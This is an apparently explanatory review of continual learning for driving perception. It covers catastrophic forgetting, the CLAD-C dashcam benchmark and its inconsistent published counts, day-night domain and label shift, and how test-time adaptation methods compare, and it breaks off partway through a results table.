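# Continual learning for driving perception: day and night, missing and rare classes, and what mean class accuracy says about safety

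## Background: how a driving model learns, and how it forgets

A perception system is the part of a self-driving or driver-assistance system that turns sensor readings, such as frames from a dashboard camera, into a description of what is on the road. The software that plans the car's path depends on this description, so it cannot make the car give way to a cyclist the perception system has missed. Modern perception systems are neural networks, which are programs that use millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an image into an answer. To train a network to recognise cyclists, engineers supply labelled examples rather than write rules, and a training procedure uses the examples to set the weights.

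The network's task is either classification or detection. In classification, it receives a picture of one object, already cut out of the scene, and picks a label from a fixed list such as pedestrian, cyclist, car, truck, bus or tricycle. In detection, it receives the whole scene and must find every object, draw a box around it and label it. A classifier can only get the label wrong, while a detector can also overlook a pedestrian, put the box in the wrong place or report an object where there is only a shadow. A car on the road needs detection, but most research on networks that keep learning has dealt with classification, and good classification results don't show how many objects a detector would have missed.

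### Ordinary training and its price

Training usually starts from a complete dataset. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues, 2025) describes the textbook assumption that the statistics of the data stay fixed and that all the training data is available before training begins. Engineers record footage, have people label it, shuffle the examples and feed them to the network in small batches. After each batch, the training procedure measures the loss, which is how far the network's answers are from the labels, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Training usually takes many passes through the dataset. Engineers often start with a pretrained network, which has already learned general visual features from another large collection of images, and train it further on the road scenes.

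Shuffling a dataset makes each batch roughly representative of the whole, with some daylight, some darkness, many cars and occasionally a tricycle. If a change to the weights helped the model recognize cars at noon but ruined its recognition of tricycles at dusk, training would correct it a few batches later. Without shuffling, that correction may come hours later or not at all.

*CLAD* (Verwimp, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a continual learning benchmark built from dashcam footage of Chinese cities, describes what happens after a driving model goes on the road. Reports come in that the model fails in snow, does not detect tricycles, and misses cars passing on the right. The engineers collect new data on these situations and retrain the model from scratch. The second version then malfunctions in cities from which they had no data, and the cycle starts again. Verwimp and colleagues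 do not think anyone can avoid all such failures, because nobody can foresee everywhere a model will drive. They aim only to reduce the resources each cycle takes.

Avoiding full retraining could save a lot of computing. According to *Continual Learning* (Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues, 2023), standard industry practice was to retrain from scratch on old and new data together. At the time, some large models already took more than 10,000 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). New data is typically a small addition to the old, so most of the computing used in retraining goes into relearning what the previous version could already do.

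Continual learning means training a model on data that arrives over time, without full access to earlier data, while trying to prevent forgetting. Online learning is a stricter form in which new samples arrive in small batches and are available for only one pass. Researchers usually compare a method with two reference points. The lower one is fine-tuning, or continued training on the new data with no measure against forgetting. The upper one is joint training on all the data together, shuffled and over many passes.

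Both the restriction on old data and the upper reference point are open to dispute. Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues examined 77 continual learning papers from conferences in 2022 and 2023 and found that all but three limited the number of stored samples, while more than half never mentioned the cost of computing. Verwimp and colleagues cite an estimate that storing ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, costs 66 cents a month, while training a model on it once costs about $500. For a company with its own servers, computing is therefore scarcer than storage. A tight memory limit makes more sense if the learning happens on a small device inside the car.

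Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Retain or to Adapt?* that joint training minimises the average loss over everything seen so far, which is the right goal only if the future will resemble that accumulated past. If the world changes permanently, old data can hold a learner back, and one that starts afresh on each new task can make fewer errors over its lifetime. The assumption seems safe for day and night, which keep recurring, but less obviously safe for things such as vehicle designs over a decade.

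### Catastrophic forgetting

Fine-tuning needs the fewest resources of any solution, but it fails because training a network on new material can make it forget what it learned before. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989, when they trained a small network first on sums that involve the number one and then on sums that involve two. The network abruptly lost the first set, as French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. A second experiment, closer to an older study of human memory, had the same result. Roger Ratcliff then found the effect in networks of several types and with material of different sizes.

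In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had speculated that the many small weight changes needed for new material would mostly cancel out in their effect on the old. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts this history and explains why the guess was wrong. The same weights serve old and new material. When the loss counts only new examples, training moves the weights towards the best setting for those examples, which is likely to be a poor setting for the old ones. Catastrophic forgetting now means any sharp loss of earlier ability caused by training on new data. McCloskey and Cohen called their result "catastrophic" because it was so much worse than the forgetting seen in people. Lack of room in the network is not the cause, because the same network can learn both tasks if their examples are interleaved.

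Recent experiments still show forgetting, even when the network has some protection against it. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), a network learned CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, in five successive tasks, with a memory of 200 samples to help it retain earlier tasks. Its accuracy on the first task fell from 98.7% to 18.5% by the end of the fifth.

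Making a network's weights harder to change helps it retain what it has learned, but also makes learning anything new harder. This trade-off is known as the stability–plasticity dilemma, and every continual learning method has to balance retaining old knowledge against learning new things.

### Two textbook settings, and why a car's stream fits neither

How much a network forgets depends on what changes between the old data and the new. In class-incremental learning, each task brings new classes. A network might learn cats and dogs first, then cows and horses, and in the end it must tell all four apart. In domain-incremental learning, the classes stay the same and their surroundings change. Among the examples in van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, are recognising objects indoors and then outdoors, and driving in different kinds of weather. (There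 is also task-incremental learning, in which the network receives the identity of the task at test time. A car gets no such hint.)

The probability of encountering an image X with correct label Y is P(Y) × P(X|Y), where P(Y) describes how often each class appears and P(X|Y) describes what members of that class look like. Label shift is a change in P(Y), and domain shift is a change in P(X|Y) while the labels keep their meaning. Class-incremental learning is the most extreme form of label shift, because the probability of every earlier class drops to zero when a new task begins and stays there. In pure domain-incremental learning, P(Y) does not change.

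The 2022 comparison measured accuracy in both settings on two standard datasets. Split MNIST divides handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, and Split CIFAR-100 divides small photographs into ten tasks of ten classes each. Accuracy was measured over all tasks at the end of training.

| Dataset and setting | Fine-tuning | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, domain-incremental | 60.1% | 98.6% |
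| Split MNIST, class-incremental | 19.9% | 98.2% |
| Split CIFAR-100, domain-incremental | 18.4% | 46.9% |
| Split CIFAR-100, class-incremental | 7.7% | 49.8% |

The 19.9% is roughly what a network would score if it recognised the last pair of digits perfectly and nothing else, since each pair makes up about a fifth of the test. Guessing would score about 50% in the version that gave 60.1%, because there the network only has to decide whether a digit is odd or even. Domain-incremental forgetting is milder in these results, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

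Which methods perform well can also depend on the setting. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, reached 63.0% on the digits in the domain-incremental setting and 20.6% in the class-incremental one, barely above fine-tuning. It reached 99.1% when it was told which task each image came from. Van de Ven and colleagues propose that protecting old skills does not help a network compare classes it has never seen together. For example, a network can learn to tell 0 from 1 and 2 from 3 and still have no basis for telling 1 from 2.

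The images from a car's camera fit neither setting, because both parts of the formula change at once. As it gets dark, vehicles and people look different, and there are fewer people about. Pedestrians become rare on a motorway and return when the car re-enters the city. In the CLAD stream, which covers three days and three nights, every class except cars disappears for some stretch. Verwimp and colleagues describe the move between motorway and city as frequent and almost sudden, nightfall as rarer and more gradual, and the weather as unpredictable. The stream does not mark where one condition ends and the next begins.

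Classes return on the road, but class-incremental tests usually follow a "no repetition" rule, under which a class never comes back after its task is over. Cossu, Graffieti and colleagues (2021), in *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?*, trace several problems with such tests to this rule, although they expect the tests to remain useful for quick experiments. Repetition helps a car's network because it sees some old classes again, but it does not remove the difficulty. A cyclist last seen at noon may reappear after dark, so the network must remember the class until then and recognise it in a form that the earlier examples did not show.

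### What researchers test on

Verwimp and colleagues surveyed the 2021 proceedings of three major conferences, CVPR and ICCV (computer vision) and NeurIPS (machine learning), to see how often published work deals with streams of this kind. They searched titles for words such as "continual", "incremental" and "forget", and had 60 papers after removing false matches. Of these, 73% included a classification problem and 3%, or about two papers, included object detection.

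The classification papers contained 188 experiments, and in 90% of them each class appeared in only one task. Another 8.5% changed the surroundings but not how often each class appeared. Only 1.5%, or about three experiments, changed the context gradually, as happens in driving. The survey covers one year and three conferences, and its authors were arguing for their own new benchmark, but a few missed papers would not close a gap this wide.

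This practice seems to have lasted. In February 2025, Mitchell and colleagues still described splitting a dataset into tasks with separate classes as the dominant setup, and observed that many researchers evaluate their methods only in this setup. *CLDyB* (2025) describes the same procedure as standard for class-incremental methods. *When Muon Meets Task Interference* (2026) also uses it, dividing CIFAR-100 into 10, 20 or 50 tasks that share no classes for its class-incremental experiments, though the paper also includes a sequence of quite different image datasets.

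Researchers now have more alternatives. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) compares fourteen benchmarks and training set-ups, five of which are purpose-built streams. These five include CLAD's classification stream; CLEAR, which tracks how objects in photographs change in appearance over several years; and CLOC, which presents photographs in chronological order and tests whether a model can predict where they were taken. But Korte and colleagues name only CLAD and CL-Bench, a 2026 test for frontier AI systems, as examples with sudden shifts inside an online stream. They call their selection illustrative, and none of these later works repeats the 2021 count, so the current share of realistic tests is unknown.

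Interest has also moved towards large pretrained models. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, reports on an October 2025 seminar where a working group judged current benchmarks "often artificial and insufficient". The organisers proposed new benchmark areas including personalisation, interaction between several agents and the deliberate removal of knowledge, but not driving.

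Korte and colleagues give a reason to doubt that results carry over from one kind of test to another. They trained a small network to imitate a second network whose weights drifted along a fixed path, and they split that path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks while keeping the total number of training samples at 10,000. The number of tasks alone changed what the small network retained. With more tasks, it did worse on the parts of the path least like the end and better on the parts similar to it. This is a toy experiment, without replay or any other defence against forgetting, but they conclude only that a comparison between methods holds for the benchmark that produced it, and that extending it to a new setting requires knowing how that setting differs. Split CIFAR-100 differs greatly from dashcam footage, so a method's high rank on it is weak evidence of how the method will do on the footage.

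## The test case: three days and three nights of dashcam footage

CLAD-C, the classification half of the CLAD benchmark, takes its images from SODA10M, a collection of road scenes that researchers from Huawei and three universities released in 2021. Han, Liang and colleagues explain in *SODA10M* that they recruited tens of thousands of taxi drivers through a crowdsourcing system. Each driver filmed the road ahead with a phone or dashboard recorder fixed at the rear-view mirror, and the researchers took one frame every ten seconds. They kept 10 million images from 32 cities, out of 100 million collected, and blurred the faces and number plates.

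Only 20,000 of these images have labelled objects, because labelling is slow. Han and colleagues estimate that a car with five cameras can take 288,000 pictures in eight hours, and that ten experienced people would need about 136 days to draw boxes around the objects in them. For SODA10M, a detection network proposed boxes and people corrected them. An image passed only if different annotators agreed, and senior annotators then checked for remaining mistakes. Every box has one of six labels: pedestrian, cyclist, car, truck, tram (which in CLAD includes buses) or tricycle.

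Han and colleagues wanted to study learning from unlabelled images. Their own labelled training set shows only Shanghai city streets in clear daytime weather, so a continual learner would have little to adapt to. For CLAD, Verwimp and colleagues set aside the unlabelled images and divided the labelled ones differently.

### From frames to a stream of objects

Verwimp and colleagues put the training images in chronological order and cropped the labelled objects to their bounding boxes. They discarded objects that were occluded or smaller than 1,024 pixels, which makes the test easier than recognising objects on the road. They padded each crop along its shorter side to make it square, added a margin, and scaled the result to 32 by 32 pixels.

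Padding and scaling leave few pixels for a pedestrian. Someone whose box measures 20 by 60 pixels is just large enough to be kept, and takes up at most 11 by 32 pixels afterward.

The training stream has 22,249 objects from 3,841 images, or nearly six per image. A batch of ten objects therefore covers about two frames and is a poor sample of traffic. *ICCV SSLAD Workshop Competition*, slides from the University of Bologna team that later won the 2021 challenge, lists the labels at the start of the stream. The first ten objects are eight trucks and two cars, and the first forty are twenty trucks, sixteen cars and four pedestrians. Some of these are probably the same vehicle seen again ten seconds later from another angle.

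At one frame every ten seconds, the 3,841 images from the three days and three nights would cover less than eleven hours of continuous driving. The stream joins recordings from different cars and drivers. CLAD's tables place them in Guangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen, though the paper's text mentions four cities without naming the fourth.

All six periods date from November 2019. The first day and night, both on the 11th, contain 5,157 and 1,154 objects. The second pair, on the 17th, contains 6,742 and 2,560. The third day, on the 20th, contains 4,517 objects, and the third night, on the 21st, contains 2,119. The daytime periods therefore supply almost three quarters of the training objects.

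### What the stream contains

The appendix to the CLAD paper gives the following numbers of objects.

| Class | Training, day | Training, night | Test, day | Test, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1,933 | 462 | 2,028 | 3,262 |
| Cyclist | 1,530 | 300 | 1,775 | 1,225 |
| Car | 7,260 | 3,028 | 13,045 | 11,773 |
| Truck | 4,691 | 1,710 | 9,053 | 2,034 |
| Tram or bus | 781 | 333 | 1,062 | 1,484 |
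| Tricycle | 221 | 0 | 105 | 69 |
| Total | 16,416 | 5,833 | 27,068 | 19,847 |

Cars and trucks make up three quarters of the training stream. Cyclists are much scarcer, with 1,530 by day and only 300 by night. The stream has 221 tricycles by day and none by night, although the test set has 69 at night. A model that recognised every daytime tricycle and no night ones would score 60% on the class.

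The test set is also darker than the training stream. Night footage contains 26% of the training objects and 42% of the test objects. The gap is widest for pedestrians, with 19% appearing at night in training and 62% in the test set. The training stream also has just 14 pedestrians in the rain and 7 on motorways, while the test set has 625 and 520.

A network can therefore score low on CLAD-C because it forgot what it learned or because it never had the examples to learn from. Joint training helps to tell these causes apart, because it uses exactly the same objects but trains on them all together, so the network doesn't forget earlier ones while learning later ones.

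### The rules of the 2021 challenge

CLAD-C first served as a competition, at a workshop of the ICCV conference in October 2021, and 49 teams took part. The organisers set four limits:

- A method could store at most 1,000 past samples, about 4.5% of the stream.
- A batch could contain at most ten new samples.
- Teams could pretrain on ImageNet and on nothing else.
- The model could have at most 105% of the parameters of a ResNet-50, a widely used image network with roughly 25 million.

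Entrants could not shuffle the stream or reuse its samples, except those stored in the memory. The model also had to be ready to classify at any moment, without heavy computation first. This ruled out methods that store samples and train a new network on them just before each test.

After each of the six periods, the organisers' code tested the model on all six classes. The final score was average mean class accuracy (AMCA), which weights every class and every test equally. The evaluation images were the same each time, so the first test included night scenes even though the model had trained on only one daytime period.

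Entrants interpreted the rules differently on whether a method could use the boundaries between periods. Verwimp and colleagues meant the stream to have no visible boundaries, but the code supplies it as six consecutive training sets. Graffieti, Borghi and Maltoni (2022), who developed the winning entry further in *Continual Learning in Real-Life Applications*, assume the boundaries are known, and their method refreshes its main memory at each one. Kurniawan, Wei and Gong (2021), who came third, treat the boundaries as unavailable in *Online Continual Learning via Multiple Deep Metric Learning and Uncertainty-guided Episodic Memory*. Verwimp and colleagues later remarked that one technique in the winning entry technically needs the boundaries, though they thought arbitrary intervals might work instead.

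The benchmark's rules are now only recommendations. In the code repository, Verwimp and colleagues list them in order of importance, with the memory limit first and the model size last, and accept departures for a good reason. Some later papers have departed from them.

### Where the sources disagree

The text of the CLAD paper gives the size of the test set as 69,881 objects, but its tables of classes and recording dates each add up to 46,915. The larger number exactly matches the test set of CLAD-D, the companion benchmark for detection, so the text most likely gives the figure for the wrong benchmark. *Prototype-Sample Relation Distillation* (2023), which tests a method that stores no old samples, repeats the 69,881. The error should not affect scores, because researchers who load the test set from the official code get the same objects, but it matters to anyone who uses the printed total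 to calculate how precise a score is.

According to the text, the test images were recorded on different days and nights from the training images. Yet the table dates 3,214 test objects to 11 November 2019, the first day of training, and 3,149 of these are from the night, which is 16% of all night objects in the test set. The training and test dates therefore overlap, contrary to the text, though this would do little harm if the objects come from other drivers or another city, as they may well do.

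The class counts also disagree, and this difference could affect results. In the paper's appendix, cars make up 46% of the training stream and tricycles 1%. *Online Analytic Exemplar-Free Continual Learning with Large Models for Imbalanced Autonomous Driving* (Zhuang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives 55% and 0.3%. Graffieti and colleagues also report 55% for cars, and they count 85 tricycles, compared with 221 in the appendix.

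These later figures probably come from the data that the organisers gave out for the challenge. The Bologna slides list 12,181 cars and 81 tricycles, or 55% and just under 0.4% of the objects. The slides and the paper give the same number of objects in each of the six periods, so they probably cover the same objects. The class counts probably differ because some labels changed between the challenge and the paper, or because one of the two tallies is wrong. Neither document explains the difference.

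The difference in tricycle counts between the two sets of labels matters for methods that keep a memory. If a method divides 1,000 places equally among six classes, each class gets about 166. The method could keep and rehearse all the tricycles if there were 81, but would have to discard some if there were 221. The slides also list 397 cyclists and one tricycle at night, while the appendix lists 300 and none, so only the appendix version has no night tricycles in training.

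Verwimp and colleagues give the crop size as 32 by 32 pixels, while the slides, Graffieti and colleagues, and Kurniawan and colleagues all give 64 by 64. The challenge probably used the larger crops, since the last three descriptions come from entrants who had handled the data. At that size, the narrow pedestrian from the earlier example would take up as much as 21 by 64 pixels. Graffieti and colleagues enlarge the crops to 224 by 224 for their network, but this cannot restore any detail lost in an earlier reduction. They also write that many of the objects are occluded, although Verwimp and colleagues report removing such objects.

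Confusion over versions began during the competition. In *Longing for example submission (both of test set and val set)*, a thread on the detection track's forum, pdpdpd2021 (2021) reported large differences between local and online scores. The scores differed because the official code and the competition website used different lists of images.

### Comparing scores from different papers

Some papers report AMCA on the test set and others on the validation set, a smaller set of 6,305 objects used to tune methods. The contents of the two sets differ greatly. Tricycles make up 3.4% of the validation set and 0.4% of the test set, and 200 of the 212 validation tricycles come from daytime Shanghai. The validation set has only 13 daytime pedestrians.

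Validation and test scores can move in opposite directions. Kurniawan and colleagues tried extra training of the network's final layer, which turns features into a class label. It raised their validation score from 64.0% to 66.1% but lowered their test score from 64.5% to 63.0%. They attributed this to overfitting and left the step out of their final method.

The winning entry scored 68.6% on the test set in 2021. A year later, Graffieti and colleagues reported 70.8% for their extended method, but on the validation set, so the 2.2-point difference is not evidence that the extension helped. Scores for the simplest baseline, fine-tuning, also vary. The CLAD paper reports 36.8%, while the Bologna slides report 43.8% for a "naive strategy", the usual name for fine-tuning. The slides do not specify the network or the evaluation set, and either could account for the gap.

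Departures from the challenge rules also make scores harder to compare. Zhuang and colleagues reach 66.3% with a pretrained network of 304 million parameters, about twelve times the challenge limit, but they store no past samples. The larger network gives their method an advantage over the 2021 entries, while storing no samples is a handicap, so comparing the scores does not show which approach is better.

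Sójka, Twardowski and colleagues (2023), in *AR-TTA*, depart furthest from the original set-up. They study test-time adaptation, in which a deployed model adjusts to incoming images without labels. They train on the first period only and test on the 17,092 images of the other five, which everyone else uses for training. Their main table also reports plain accuracy, in which cars count for far more than tricycles. Their 83.7% on "CLAD-C" therefore does not show that their model would beat the challenge winner's 68.6%.

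Comparisons are safest within a single paper, where all methods normally share the same labels, crops and evaluation set. Between papers, a lead of two or three points means little unless both used the same version of the data and the same rules. Such differences are less likely to explain larger gaps. The challenge winner beat the fine-tuning baseline by almost 32 points, several times the seven-point difference between the two fine-tuning scores. That lead reflects the winner's whole method, including image enlargement and data augmentation, and not just protection against forgetting.

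## The change from day to night, and adapting to it without labels

When a car drives from day into night, its perception model faces domain shift and label shift at once.

Verwimp and colleagues trace both to a change of context, which covers the place, the weather and the time of day. In their account, a new context changes the distribution of images the model receives, P(X), but not the correct label for a given image, P(Y|X). For example, a picture of a cyclist is labeled "cyclist" whether it was taken by day or at night.

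The assumption of fixed labels is safe for clear pictures but not entirely safe for unclear ones. If a dark, blurred crop could show either a pedestrian or a cyclist, the better guess depends on which is more common at that hour, so label shift can change the best answer for the same pixels.

The mix of objects in CLAD-C changes between day and night. Pedestrians make up 12% of the training objects by day and 8% at night, while cars go from 44% to 52%. In the test set, the share of pedestrians instead rises from 7% by day to 16% at night, so a model that learned from the training stream to expect fewer pedestrians after dark would be wrong about the test set.

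### What darkness does to a camera image

A camera sensor counts photons, and the count varies at random by about its square root. By day, a pixel might collect 10,000 photons from a patch of road, with a variation of about 100, or 1%. If it collects only 100 at night, the variation is about 10, or 10%. Amplifying the signal brightens the picture but also amplifies this noise. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves.

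Dark clothing against a dark road leaves little contrast, so part of a pedestrian's outline can disappear. Colours fade too, and tinted street lamps distort those that remain. Headlights saturate the pixels they fall on, and their glare hides whatever is next to them. An oncoming cyclist may appear only as a lamp and a few lit edges.

*DarkDriving* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the same scene changes between day and night. An automated car drove the same routes by day and by night on a closed 69-acre test field, with other vehicles parked in the same places. This produced 9,538 pairs of images aligned to within centimetres, with the night images covering twelve combinations of street lighting and headlight settings. The camera took ten frames a second by day and six at night, to allow longer exposures. In the average pair, the typical gap between matching pixels was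 nearly half the range from black to white (a signal-to-noise ratio of 6.58 decibels). The car drove at about 9 miles per hour to avoid motion blur, so images from normal night driving would probably be worse.

### How far daytime training carries

To find out which changes hurt a driving model most, Verwimp and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for ten passes using only objects from Shanghai city streets by day in clear weather. They then tested it on the other conditions in the CLAD-C data, and it clearly did worst at night. The test doesn't isolate the effect of light, because the night footage also has a different mix of classes and comes partly from other cities.

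Verwimp and colleagues warn that the result does not show every difficulty, because transfer is not symmetric. A network trained on motorways would do worse in the city than a city-trained network would on motorways, since motorway footage has few pedestrians and cyclists. The same argument applies to light, since CLAD-C's night training footage has far fewer cyclists than its daytime footage and no tricycles at all. Appearance may add to the asymmetry. A daytime network can rely on colour and texture, which vanish after dark, whereas a night-time network has to use cues such as lit outlines, some of which are also present by day.

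DarkDriving gives a cleaner test because it shows the same places by day and night. Wang and colleagues tested a standard detector, YOLOv11, already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, on finding cars in the night images. It scored 0.316 in average precision, a measure that runs from 0 to 1, where a box here counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. After they trained the detector further on daytime images from the same test field, its score at night nearly halved, to 0.166. There is no daytime score for comparison, so the full gap between day and night remains unknown.

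Brightening night images before detection can help, but making them look more like daylight doesn't guarantee a better score. Wang and colleagues tried several networks that make night images look like day. Retinexformer brought the images much closer to their daytime counterparts, yet the original detector's score fell from 0.316 to 0.173. SNR-Aware raised the score of the detector with extra daytime training from 0.166 to 0.550. That gain probably overstates the benefit, because Wang and colleagues split each drive at random into training and test images, so the brightening network had trained on nearly the same views. On night images from nuScenes, a dataset recorded on public roads, SNR-Aware raised a camera-only detector's score from 0.134 to 0.148.

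DarkDriving has labels for cars only, because the closed field had few other road users. It therefore provides no evidence about pedestrians or cyclists, who are smaller and usually carry less lighting.

In *Continual Adaptation*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on ordinary urban scenes with several classes, though they too report one score per condition and none per class. The detector had been trained on 19,395 clear daytime images. Without adaptation, it scored 35.5% on clear nights, 33.4% in daytime fog, 29.6% in rain at dusk and 13.2% in rain at night. Rain and darkness together were far worse than daytime fog or a clear night. CLAD-C offers little evidence about this combination, since only 5% of its training objects come from rainy weather.

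### Adapting to images that have no labels

Engineers can collect night footage and have people label it, but a car that encounters unfamiliar darkness while driving has only unlabeled images. Test-time adaptation methods use only these images, and they combine up to three techniques.

The simplest way to adapt without labels is to recompute the network's normalisation statistics. Many image networks contain layers that rescale each internal signal x to (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation during training. If all signals are weaker at night, these values no longer match. The method replaces them with the mean and standard deviation of the signal over the current batch of images, which requires no training. If the only change were that every signal weakened by the same factor, this would undo it completely.

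Self-training goes further and changes the weights. The method starts with two identical copies of the network, a teacher and a student. For each batch, the teacher produces a probability for every class, and the student trains on these probabilities as if they were labels. The teacher's weights then become α times their old values plus (1 − α) times the student's weights. With α close to 1, the teacher moves only slightly towards the student, so a single bad batch hardly affects it. Other methods have no teacher and train the network to be more confident in its own answers.

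A small memory of labelled images from the original training can keep this process from drifting. AR-TTA, proposed by Sójka and colleagues, blends each incoming image with a stored one, weighting the new image by λ and the stored one by 1 − λ. It blends the teacher's prediction and the stored label in the same proportion, so part of the student's training target is known to be correct even when the teacher's prediction is wrong.

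AR-TTA also handles normalisation more cautiously. It keeps the statistics from training and mixes them with those of the current batch, in the proportions 1 − β and β. To set β, the method measures the distance D between the batch's statistics and those it used just before, calculates 1 − e^(−γD), and smooths the result over time. The training values are almost unchanged when D is small and shift further towards the batch's as D grows. The constant γ sets how strongly β responds to D.

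### Why most methods did worse than no adaptation

Sójka and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the first day of CLAD-C and then let each method adapt to the remaining five periods in batches of ten. The table gives their 2023 results in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Plain accuracy, day | Plain accuracy, night | Plain accuracy, all | AMCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, no adaptation | 86.6 | 71.2 | 81.3 | 57.6 |
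| Recomputed statistics only | 72.2 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 48.3 |
| TENT | 72.4 | 69.8 | 71.5 | 47.6 |
| CoTTA | 72.4 | 72.9 | 72.6 | 44.8 |
| RMT without memory | 73.9 | 79.3 | 75.1 | 48.4 |
| AR-TTA without memory | 87.2 | 77.1 | 83.9 | 59.6 |
| AR-TTA | 87.8 | 75.7 | 83.7 | 63.1 |

Two more published methods, EATA and SAR, scored almost exactly the same as recomputing the statistics alone. These five methods all scored between 71% and 73%, about ten points below the frozen model, which ran without adaptation. Most of the loss came during the day periods, when the model had the least to adapt to. On the night periods, the five methods were within about two points of the frozen model.

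All five rely on the statistics of the current batch, and a batch of ten objects from a dashcam covers only about two frames. Suppose a signal in the network responds to large flat surfaces, with a value of 10 for trucks and 4 for cars, and that in training it had a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3. After normalisation, a truck gets +1.3 and a car −0.7. A batch with eight trucks and two cars, which is how the CLAD-C training stream begins, has a mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 2.4, so a truck gets only +0.5. In a batch of ten trucks, each would get 0, and the signal would no longer help identify them as trucks. The method handles a change in the mix of classes (label shift) as if it were a change in the light (domain shift).

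The same technique works well on the tests researchers usually design it for. On CIFAR10C, a set of small photographs with added noise, blur and other distortions, recomputing the statistics raised accuracy from 56.5% to 75.0%, also in batches of ten. The images are shuffled, so each batch contains a mix of classes, and the distortions are severe enough that even a rough correction helps. On CIFAR10.1, which differs only slightly from the original training photographs, the same step lowered accuracy from 88.3% to 81.3%. When the shift is mild, the harm from using small batches therefore outweighs the benefit of the correction.

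Sójka and colleagues tested AR-TTA's components and found that the cautious normalisation accounted for nearly all of its gain in plain accuracy. A teacher and student reached 71.1% on CLAD-C with fully recomputed statistics and 83.8% with blended statistics. Adding the memory didn't raise this further. The memory does seem to improve average mean class accuracy, which was 59.6% without it and 63.1% with it, perhaps because it holds classes in numbers as equal as possible, while the stream is mostly cars and trucks. But the scores varied by about three points between runs, so three runs are too few to be sure. With a simple memory added, TENT, EATA, CoTTA and SAR all scored 51% or below, still well short of the frozen model's 57.6%.

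AR-TTA's advantage also depends on a setting, γ, that could not easily be chosen automatically in a car. Sójka and colleagues used a γ of 0.1 for CLAD-C and 10 for the artificially distorted images, and found that raising it helped on CIFAR10C and hurt on CLAD-C. An engineer would therefore have to know beforehand whether the car would meet mild or severe changes. AR-TTA's default memory of 2,000 images is also large for this test. It is twice the limit of the 2021 challenge and equal to over a third of the number of objects in the first period, though a memory of 500 gave about the same plain accuracy.

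Later results with detectors fit the same pattern. In experiments by Li and colleagues, no adaptation method beat the unadapted detector on clear nights. Their method scored 35.3% and an earlier one, SKIP, scored 32.6%, compared with 35.5% without adaptation. On rainy nights, the unadapted detector scored 13.2%, and the two methods raised this to 18.2% and 17.3%.

Self-training can also make a model more confident without making it more accurate. Many methods reduce the entropy of the model's answers. For a yes-or-no answer with probability q, entropy is −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), which falls as q moves from 1/2 towards either 0 or 1. A model that is unsure whether a shape is a cyclist can therefore reduce entropy by becoming certain that it isn't, even if it is. If the teacher makes this mistake, the student learns it, and the teacher picks it up again when it is updated from the student.

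Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, adapt models that turn camera images into a planned path, using a signal from outside the perception system. Their method compares where the model expected the car to be by now with where it actually is, and undoes any update that makes this prediction worse. It also keeps the weights close to a running average of their recent values. In one model, severe artificial noise raised the collision rate of the planned paths from 0.29% to 0.95%. Adapting on confidence alone lowered it to 0.92%, and the full method lowered it to 0.72%, which left about two thirds of the increase. Without the rule for undoing updates, the rate was 0.96%, slightly worse than with no adaptation.

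A check on the car's own motion needs no labels, but it tests perception only indirectly. A car can be exactly where the model predicted even when the model fails to detect someone on the pavement. Fang and colleagues tested on artificial noise, fog, snow and changes in brightness, not on real night footage with headlights and street lamps.

### Keeping a separate version for each condition

Another way to deal with the dark might be to use one model at night and another by day. RMT did better than AR-TTA in plain accuracy over the three nights but much worse by day, so a system that could switch between models might avoid the trade-off. RMT's lead came from the first two nights, and on the third it fell below the frozen model.

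Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report for ICCV VCL 2023 Challenge*, built such a system for a competition on simulated driving. A small network classifies each image as day or night and sends the night images to a detector trained on artificially darkened pictures, so the main detector never has to adapt to darkness. The network classified 94.5% of the validation images correctly, with dawn and dusk counted as night. Average precision rose from 48.1% to 48.5%, a small gain for adding a second detector, though the simulated nights may also be easier than real ones.

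Tian, Nayan and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to many conditions in *KROMA* and let each version keep learning. They first tried existing methods for adapting without labels on K-Radar, a set of real drives in varied weather and light, and found that updates could make the detector worse. They therefore gave all methods, including their own, the correct labels as the frames arrived. KROMA shows what happens to a detector's knowledge when conditions go away and come back, but it does not solve the problem of missing labels.

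KROMA uses a camera, a laser scanner and radar. A small network classifies the weather, the type of road and the lighting, and KROMA registers a change in conditions only after several frames give the same result. For each combination of conditions, it stores a separate set of adjustments to a shared detector whose weights stay fixed, and it reloads them when that combination returns. For a new combination, it tests all the stored versions on the latest labelled frames and starts from the one with the lowest loss. As it learns, it retrains on some earlier frames from the same condition and penalises large changes from the starting point. It also keeps the best version so far, in case later updates make performance worse.

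To measure forgetting, Tian and colleagues took nine drives, split the training part of each into three, and ran through all nine conditions three times. They tested the detector on a condition at the end of each visit and again at the start of the next, after it had adapted to the other eight. Forgetting is the drop between these two scores, averaged over the nine conditions. Any rise counts as zero, so it can't cancel out a loss elsewhere. The table shows four of the eight methods, with scores given as average precision for 3D boxes, in per cent.

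| Method | Score after first visit | Score after third visit | Forgotten before second visit | Forgotten before third visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTAOD | 43.3 | 55.9 | 11.6 points | 17.5 points |
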